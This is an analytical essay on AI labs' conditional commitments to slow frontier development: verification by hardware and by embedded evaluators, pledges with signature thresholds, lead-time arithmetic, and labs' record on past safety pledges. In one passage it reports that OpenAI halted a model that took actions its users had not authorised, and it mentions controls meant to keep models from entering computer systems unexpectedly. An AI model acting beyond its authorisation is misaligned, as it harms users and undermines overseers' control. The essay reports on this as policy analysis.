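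Any agreement based on hardware must also specify how much of that hardware inspectors would watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes a threshold above which inspectors would have to check all computing, and leaves open whether a lab could break an agreement with ordinary consumer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists algorithmic progress and training spread across several sites among the factors that affect how much hardware to watch. As algorithms improve, a smaller cluster can do the same work, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold.

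### Evaluators inside the lab

A person working inside a lab might notice much of what a meter would not record. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would check whether a company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. They could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

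On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that they have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of three tiers of access. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

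METR can also publish without permission, but Anthropic can make it remove information in a few categories the company defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR may have to leave these kinds of information out of its reports, whereas Infobae says employees can't share them with METR at all. If Infobae is right, a lab with similar rules could hide an important algorithmic advance from its evaluators.

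Six people also can't watch everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. This objection is serious if their job is to judge the company's overall safety, but it matters less if they only have to check a few specific promises about training runs.

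### Who appoints and pays them

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners show that outsiders can work permanently inside a company that has a great deal to keep confidential. But Anthropic, not a regulator, chose METR, and Anthropic also runs the system of tiers. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that auditing would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle the details and make them public, as the Los Angeles Times reported.

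METR takes no payment from the labs and relies on donations. In August it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But labs do give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR can look for other donors if one withdraws, but it can't get access to Anthropic without the company's consent.

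Individual evaluators may have conflicts of interest too, especially if they own shares in a lab or hope to work there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. It also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit.

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of the company's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November it said another had understated how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. Accusing a lab of breaking a pact would be a much bigger step, and an evaluator might hesitate if it expected to lose access. The labs could reduce this pressure by agreeing to treat expelling an evaluator as a breach.

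### What rivals would hear

An evaluator in A's office helps B little unless B hears what the evaluator finds. METR's right to publish lets rivals learn of a breach when everyone else does, but it doesn't oblige METR to warn them quickly. METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration took about 11 weeks, and METR published it a week later. A delay that long near the end of a race could cause a pact to fail.

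A direct report to B would be faster, but passing competitive information between rivals could increase the antitrust risk and might make labs less open with evaluators who work for several of them. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence it could use. To protect such evidence, an evaluator could tell rivals only whether a lab had kept to the agreed terms.

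Both sides would need evaluators for a conditional commitment to work, because METR's team at Anthropic can help OpenAI trust Anthropic but not the reverse.

### Certifying a six-week delay

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run is a good test of what an evaluator could confirm. To answer the complaint at techtrenches.dev that outsiders can't check it, an evaluator would have to certify that:

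- Anthropic really had planned to start in November, as shown by plans and bookings of computing time made before it decided to wait
- the run hadn't started early at any of the company's sites
- the staff and chips it freed hadn't gone to other work on capabilities
- Anthropic had finished the security and alignment work that was the reason for the delay, judged by criteria it had set beforehand.

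The original plan and the start of training are mostly matters of record. METR's team had access by mid-October, so it could have seen the plan before the November date passed. It would be harder to establish what the staff and chips did in the meantime, because the evaluator would have to account for many small experiments as well as one large run. The evaluator could not judge whether the preparations were complete unless Anthropic had written down what "complete" meant.

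Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones raises similar problems. An evaluator would need a log of every job that used the model. Because safety work is exempt, the evaluator would also have to decide whether each job was really safety work. According to the techtrenches.dev post, Amodei's essay says an evaluator could make that judgement but doesn't say that anyone is checking.

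### Trade secrets and security

If an evaluator says only that a lab has kept its promise, rivals have to take the evaluator's word for it. METR's November report came close to this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal, as Infobae reported. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

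This suits Anthropic, but McCandlish has a point, because a pact to slow down would defeat its purpose if checking it taught every lab how to develop AI faster. However, a cheating lab could use the same argument to hide the evidence. To address this, the rivals could choose a second evaluator to read the full evidence in confidence and say whether the first evaluator's conclusion was sound.

Each additional evaluator also gives thieves another target. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the lab's own computers and never taking copies of its models.

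Cryptography might eventually let a lab prove what it had computed without revealing how. For now, these proofs are far too slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that one method would process about one token (a word or part of a word) every 13 minutes. Earlier methods also fail to keep a model's architecture private, one of the things labs most want to protect.

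## How many developers have to take part

If Anthropic and OpenAI agree to slow down but Google, xAI and DeepSeek don't, those three can race ahead without breaking any promise, and an evaluator inside Anthropic can't report on them. A lab that offers to slow down "if others do" therefore has to decide how many others have to join.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds nobody until a set number of parties have signed it. Crowdfunding works this way when backers pay only if a project reaches its target. The smallest case is a contract that takes effect once two labs have signed. With more labs, the number of signatures required affects what a lab can gain by staying out.

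Suppose five labs start level, and a lab that races is nine times as likely to win as one that paces, as in the two-lab example. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if all five pace and rises by six points for each lab that races, up to 40%. A catastrophe now scores −60 for every lab instead of 0. (At 0, no lab would gain by joining a pact that left anyone out.)

| Labs that pace | Payoff to each pacing lab | Payoff to each racing lab |
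|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | – |
| 4 | −3.1 | 48.6 |
| 3 | −9.5 | 20.2 |
| 2 | −14.3 | 5.5 |
| 1 | −18.6 | −4.3 |
| 0 | – | −12.0 |

Without a pledge, each lab does better by racing whatever the others do, so they all race and get −12.

If a pledge takes effect only when all five labs sign, no lab can gain by staying out, because its refusal means everyone races. Signing is also safe, since a lab that signs never has to slow down alone. But any one lab can block the pledge, perhaps because it sees little danger. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is only 59%.

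A pledge that needs only three signatures is much harder to block. If each lab again has a 90% chance of signing, at least three of the five sign 99% of the time. But the labs have a reason not to sign. If three sign, their payoffs rise from −12 to −9.5, while the payoffs of the two that stay out rise to 20.2. Neither outsider wants to join, because a fourth signatory would get only −3.1. Every lab would prefer to be one of the two outsiders, so they may all wait for others to sign.

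Requiring all five signatures avoids this only if the labs stick to the requirement. If four sign and the fifth refuses, the four would do better to go ahead with the slowdown anyway, getting −3.1 each instead of −12. If the fifth lab expects them to do that, it will refuse and get 48.6. The four therefore need a way to stop themselves from lowering the threshold.

People may insist that everyone take part even when they would gain from a partial agreement. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four set up a scheme that punished members who didn't contribute to a shared fund. Joining was voluntary, outsiders still benefited from the fund, and the scheme went ahead only if everyone who had joined voted for it. Players often voted against a scheme that left somebody out, even when its members would have earned more by going ahead. If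 developers behaved the same way, a holdout couldn't count on the others to proceed without it. But a company's board may be less willing than a student in an experiment to give up a gain because an outsider would gain more.

Labs could also choose their own thresholds. One might promise to slow down if at least two others do, and another only if all four do. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested offers of this kind in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism*. Group members repeatedly decided whether to contribute to a public good, and each could offer to contribute only if enough people did so in total. They contributed more than people who could not set conditions. The repetition matters because it let people adjust their offers after seeing what others would accept, and labs may have time for only a few rounds.

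*Price carbon — I will if you will* (MacKay, Cramton and colleagues, 2015) proposes that countries negotiate a common carbon price instead of setting separate targets, so that the size of each country's contribution depends on the others'. It illustrates the principle with ten players who each have $10. Every dollar that a player puts into a pot is doubled and divided equally among all ten, so the player gets back only 20 cents of it. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing. But if everyone must contribute the lowest amount that anyone pledges, a selfish player can safely pledge all $10, and if all ten do, each ends up with $20.

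Labs could likewise agree to a common speed limit, but it would be only as strict as the least willing lab would accept. The climate proposal would pay poorer countries to accept a higher carbon price. Leading labs could similarly offer computing power or safety research to a reluctant lab that is behind.

### A walkout by researchers

In May 2026, a proposal published online applied the threshold idea to employees. Researchers at frontier labs would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers across the labs made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal was inspired by biologists who had agreed to halt research on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

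If the total number of signatures triggers the walkout, most of them could come from the two labs with the most worried staff, and the walkout would put the other labs ahead. If the trigger instead requires a minimum number from every lab, a lab with few worried researchers can block the walkout, just as one lab can block the five-lab pledge by refusing to sign.

A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, without naming the labs. This would protect the signatories and let them see when the trigger was close, but they couldn't see which labs would lose staff. If the signatories' names were also secret, a researcher who signed and then kept working would lose no reputation.

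The organisers would still have to check that signatories work at the labs, since fake signatures could set off a walkout too early. The author considered using work email addresses but found no way to do so without risk. People who change jobs would also need to withdraw their pledges.

A researcher who walks out might be fired, and one on an American H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Signing the July petition was a much smaller commitment, because it didn't oblige anyone to stop work.

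The proposed list of labs included DeepSeek and Alibaba. Researchers there might face government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job, so fewer of them might sign. But leaving out those labs could deter Western researchers who don't want China to overtake their employers. One reader of the proposal thought that less trustworthy labs, including Meta and xAI, were only two to five months behind, and that a year-long halt would therefore fail without people from xAI.

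### How much time a lead buys

A pact that leaves some developers out can still gain time if its members are ahead. Suppose they lead by L months and slow to a fraction s of full speed, while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders catch up after

L/(1 − s) months.

At half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months and a four-month lead lasts eight.

Suppose the leaders are six months ahead and slow to half speed while outsiders continue at full speed. The outsiders catch up after 12 months. In that time the leaders make six months' worth of progress, so they reach any given level of capability up to six months later than they otherwise would. Slowing down more doesn't increase this delay. If the leaders stop completely, the outsiders catch up after six months, and the delay is again six months. Unless the leaders are willing to fall behind, they can delay AI by at most the length of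 their lead.

Estimates of that lead vary. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The two groups overlap because most Chinese companies release their best models openly.

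These figures compare publicly released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the gap because American labs often wait longer to release their strongest models. At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months, after Washington had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs had made their models harder to copy.

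| Lead | Lasts at half speed | Lasts at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

American labs have shorter leads over each other than over foreign labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI were two months ahead of Google and slowed to half speed while Google kept its pace, Google would catch up in four months. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A pact among companies in one country therefore needs nearly all of that country's leading labs, even if it can work for a while without foreign ones.

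### Why followers might slow down too

The formula assumes that outsiders' speed doesn't depend on the leaders. But outsiders make some of their progress by following the leaders, and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in another rider's slipstream. These labs can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), use methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later.

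The Institute for Progress, a think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation, also by its estimate, recovers about six and a half of those months for the Chinese labs. If they lost that benefit completely, American labs working at half speed would stay ahead for 26 months instead of 13. The true figure probably lies between the two, because the Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned. The estimate of distillation's benefit also relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's published experiments.

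The effect depends on how the leaders slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in research, to shrink the United States' lead but probably not erase it. Withholding finished models might preserve the lead or even widen it, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from. But the labs would keep building more capable systems in private, so safety research would have less time to catch up than under the other limits.

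American labs are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, Chinese labs will start further behind, but they will also depend less on American progress and so have less reason to slow down when American labs do. Policymakers who count the full benefit of blocking distillation therefore shouldn't also assume that Chinese labs would slow down.

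In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks America's lead of a few months in research matters less than its advantage in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which he estimates makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. If the American lab slowed to half speed, it would still move at 95% of the Chinese lab's speed. It would lose its lead very slowly and could speed up again if it had to.

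This picture is much more hopeful than the table's, but it assumes that computing power turns into research speed and that followers don't copy the results. Chinese labs have stayed no more than about seven months behind despite having less computing power, so copying or some other source of progress must be making up for much of the shortfall. Parrack also considers a case in which China pools its computing power and the United States can't, which would shrink the gap between individual labs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a similar but smaller national ratio of roughly seven to one, with about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China.

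Parrack also makes an argument that doesn't depend on that ratio. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might delay it less than it appears to. Slowing down could also give labs time to improve their security, which matters because a lead of any length is worth little if a foreign state can steal the models.

### Whether China has to take part

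At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said American companies couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he thought they could slow down by as much as their lead allowed. If they slowed by more, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. So he accepts the same limit as the formula, and wants to raise it by restricting China's access to chips and American models.

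In the September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if labs used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He thinks current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. In November, he wrote that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small".

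Even one extra year is longer than most of the estimated leads. A pact without China could provide that year only if the followers slowed too, or if export controls and security widened the gap. Amodei proposes seeking coordination with China as his third step, and he welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September. But he doesn't make a domestic slowdown conditional on a deal with China.

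Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the risk can't become very small without many years of slowdown. They doubt that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Since the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown they think is needed, they conclude that an international agreement is probably necessary. They read Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown would be enough, though they acknowledge he doesn't say so explicitly.

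Most of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. A nine-month lead covers three-quarters of the time needed if alignment takes one year, but only 15% if it takes five. Even a 13-month lead would cover less than a quarter of five years. More optimistic assumptions about how much followers would slow can therefore make the lead long enough for Amodei's shorter timetable, but they make little difference to Lifland's.

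Lifland's group and Amodei also differ over what to do first. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind and try to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would presumably consider a failed negotiation more harmful than the group would, because the United States would have lost part of its lead.

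A refusal by China to take part is a strong objection to a slowdown lasting several years, but a weak one to more modest measures. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed legal wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which even a four-month lead over China would cover. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestone by about two weeks if it stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Testing and reporting requirements would have a smaller effect still. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times.

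It is uncertain whether China would join a longer slowdown. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a treaty, argues that China should want one too if it guarantees that other countries will stop. But Beijing dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026). In the plan, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, which gave Beijing a reason to distrust it.

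Measures that lengthen the lead may therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would instead give the United States more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are plausible, but China also has leverage. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points to China's control over exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

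American politics could also prevent a slowdown, even if the United States' lead is large enough to allow one. Trump opposed slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Others would accept a slowdown once the United States is further ahead. Qian asked several people in Washington who held this view how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

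## Whether labs have kept promises that cost them something

Labs A and B in the example have no history, but real labs have made safety promises since at least 2018. A rival can look at what happened to those promises to get some idea of what a lab would do once a pact went against its interests. A promise tests a lab only when its condition is met and the lab would be better off breaking it. Most of the labs' promises never reached that point, and the labs rewrote some of them before they could.

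### OpenAI's promises to help a rival and to share its chips

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 made what may still be the most drastic conditional promise in the industry. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

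OpenAI itself judges nearly everything in that condition, including whether a rival is careful enough and how close it is to AGI. A lab's leaders may also find it hard to believe that a rival is near AGI and they are not. OpenAI has never announced that anyone met the condition. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman, approached Anthropic about a merger. But the board apparently wanted a new chief executive and wasn't applying the Charter, and the companies didn't merge.

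How much OpenAI gives up by keeping this promise depends on its chance of winning the race. Suppose both labs are racing, with the original 40% risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI has only a 10% chance of winning, it gives up 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 6 points by dropping out. If it has a 40% chance, it gives up 24. A rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years might be only slightly ahead, so the suggested trigger could require OpenAI to drop out while it still had a lot to lose.

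In July 2023, OpenAI promised to give up something easier to measure. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. The four years had not run out, so OpenAI could in principle have made up the difference in other safety work. Even so, of the promises on record that required a sacrifice, this one comes closest to having simply been broken.

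### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be and sets out the safeguards each level requires. Anthropic pledged that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up. The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly.

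The policy first had consequences in May 2025, when tests suggested that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic released the model with the stricter ASL-3 protections, as it had promised to do in that case. The safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic didn't have to pause.

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out contained no such definition. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that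 a model was getting close to the threshold, and those were missing. Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its version history, but not in the main text of that page, so a rival relying on the promise would have had to read very closely to learn that it was gone.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of the policy, the company would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

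This rule is understandable, because a lab that is well ahead risks little by waiting, while one in a close race may lose first place to a less careful developer. But Amodei has since written that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic measures its own lead, and unless a few months counts as significant, it will seldom have to pause.

The June statement covers a different situation, in which other developers verifiably slow down too. Neither covers a close race in which nobody else slows down and Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready, which is when keeping the 2023 pledge would have hurt the company most. Anthropic openly dropped that pledge before it had announced any pause under it, so nobody can say whether the company would have kept it.

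According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, Anthropic began one of the delays that most hurt its competitive position in the same month that it dropped its promise to make such delays. But a lab loses less by holding back a release than by pausing training, because it can still use the model in its own research.

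### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

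Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy extended an idea that the leading labs had been writing into their policies for more than a year. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, as long as Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Google DeepMind warned in early 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

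These clauses are conditional commitments in reverse, since the lab reserves the right to take less care if its rivals do. Everyone can believe it would, because a lab under competitive pressure will usually want to take less care anyway. One careless developer can therefore lower the standard for all the others. Suppose three labs' safeguards score 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, and the two careful labs may drop to one point above the worst. Both can then fall to 5. OpenAI's rule about staying more protective than its rival prevents a further drop, but the careful labs have already lost 4 and 3 points because of the third lab's decision.

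The labs argue in their defence that their own safeguards achieve little once somebody else has released the same capability without any. This is a fairly good argument about misuse, since a terrorist will pick whichever model refuses least. It's much weaker for loss of control, because a lab's own system is no safer if a competitor's might escape too.

OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly, so rivals should at least hear of one. No adjustment under the clause is publicly known.

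### Scores for the pledges of 2023 and 2024

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing, watermarks for AI-generated content and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half.

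Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, one of the more expensive commitments. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The researchers counted only public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would also have scored zero, and the figures are a lower limit on what the companies did. But good behaviour that a rival can't see does little to help it decide whether to trust a promise.

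At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by others, agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Keeping that promise could require a company to give up a model, but each company chooses its own thresholds.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks published by twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. The scores measure how much the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. A company whose framework scored 8% could follow it fully and still do very little.

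A lab in a hurry can break even promises that are easy to keep. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was honouring them. Writing up test results is much easier than slowing down, so the delay is a bad sign for larger promises, though publishing a document late is a minor offence.

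### The September exchange

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of four labs endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote of the essay that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct".

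None of these statements is conditional. Musk agreed with an essay, and Hassabis approved of a direction. When asked about a joint pause at Davos, Hassabis said "I think so", but he was talking about what he would advocate, not what Google would do. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wasn't among the four.

Musk's agreement has a precedent. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The labs carried on, and Musk founded xAI the same year. He hadn't broken his word, since the letter asked everyone to stop together, but his signature was no guide to what he would do if the others kept going.

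Altman went further than Musk or Hassabis by promising to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also wrote that AI progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and monitoring have significant costs. He didn't say how much slower, so nobody could later show that OpenAI had gone too fast.

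That night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". What the companies did over the next few weeks didn't settle the question. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, which looked bad, although a model released in September has done most of its training before then. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt probably cost OpenAI a good deal. But the problem was that the model did things its users hadn't authorised, and a company with no commitment to pacing might also hesitate to sell such a product.

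The promises about evaluators are easier to assess. Anthropic made its offer unconditionally and announced METR's access 33 days later. Altman set no date for his promise, and the first relevant deadlines for OpenAI came from the White House.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and outside auditing. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force and set some dates (CNA, 2026).

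| Deadline | What the companies said they would do | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
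| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent committee of the board review compliance | "Will aim to" |

Outsiders should be able to check at least some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor by December 31. But nobody can yet say what it would mean for OpenAI to be "slower than it otherwise could be".

But the deadlines don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. They also apply equally to all six companies, so a company that meets them gives up little to the other five. In the original table, the temptation to break a promise to pace is 18 points. On that scale, a company might lose a point or less by hiring an auditor. A lab that misses the deadlines will therefore give its rivals good reason to doubt its larger promises, but meeting them will show only that the lab keeps small ones.

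### Anthropic's six-week delay

The biggest sacrifice any lab has announced since the September exchange may be Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, and Amodei gave a somewhat different account in his essay of 30 November.

| | Prospectus | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, from November to January |
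| Purpose | To prevent theft of model weights and intellectual property | Mainly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment |
| Presented as | A possible cost to investors | A higher standard, adopted before anything went wrong |

The lengths are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month, but the purposes differ slightly. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) both report that the prospectus attributed the delay to protection against theft, with no mention of alignment. Anthropic may have broadened the purpose in the five weeks between the two documents, or its lawyers may have thought investors cared only about theft. The difference matters because any lab has selfish reasons to prevent the theft of its most valuable asset, while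 improving alignment also protects people outside the company. A delay to improve alignment is therefore stronger evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for others.

Some of the coverage also confused separate measures. NDTV's headline referred to a halt in training, but Anthropic was postponing a run it hadn't started. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. Amodei did mention release delays, but those were separate decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, weren't good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

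#### What the delay cost

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. If Anthropic's lead was three months, Anthropic gave up nearly half of it. Amodei added that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also moved staff to alignment, security and monitoring. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from pretraining and other capabilities work, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is only about 2% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but surely a larger share of those who can train a frontier model. Some of them might have had less to do anyway while the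 pretraining run waited.

Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which Amodei described as typical of what AI tools were uncovering across the industry. In 2023 it was among the companies that promised the White House to invest in protecting their model weights. It can fairly claim to have kept that promise, since it did invest, but three years later it judged its own security too weak for its next model.

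The commercial cost will be hard to measure. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. On quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, that is at least $13.4 billion, so the company can't go long without new models. But it released two on 9 November, and they won't be six months old until May. Any lost sales will probably come later in 2027, when they will be hard to separate from other changes in the company's revenue.

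WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Anthropic's shares kept rising after that morning's gain and closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay. However, techtrenches.dev points out that MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that the market approved of the delay.

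#### A cost without a promise

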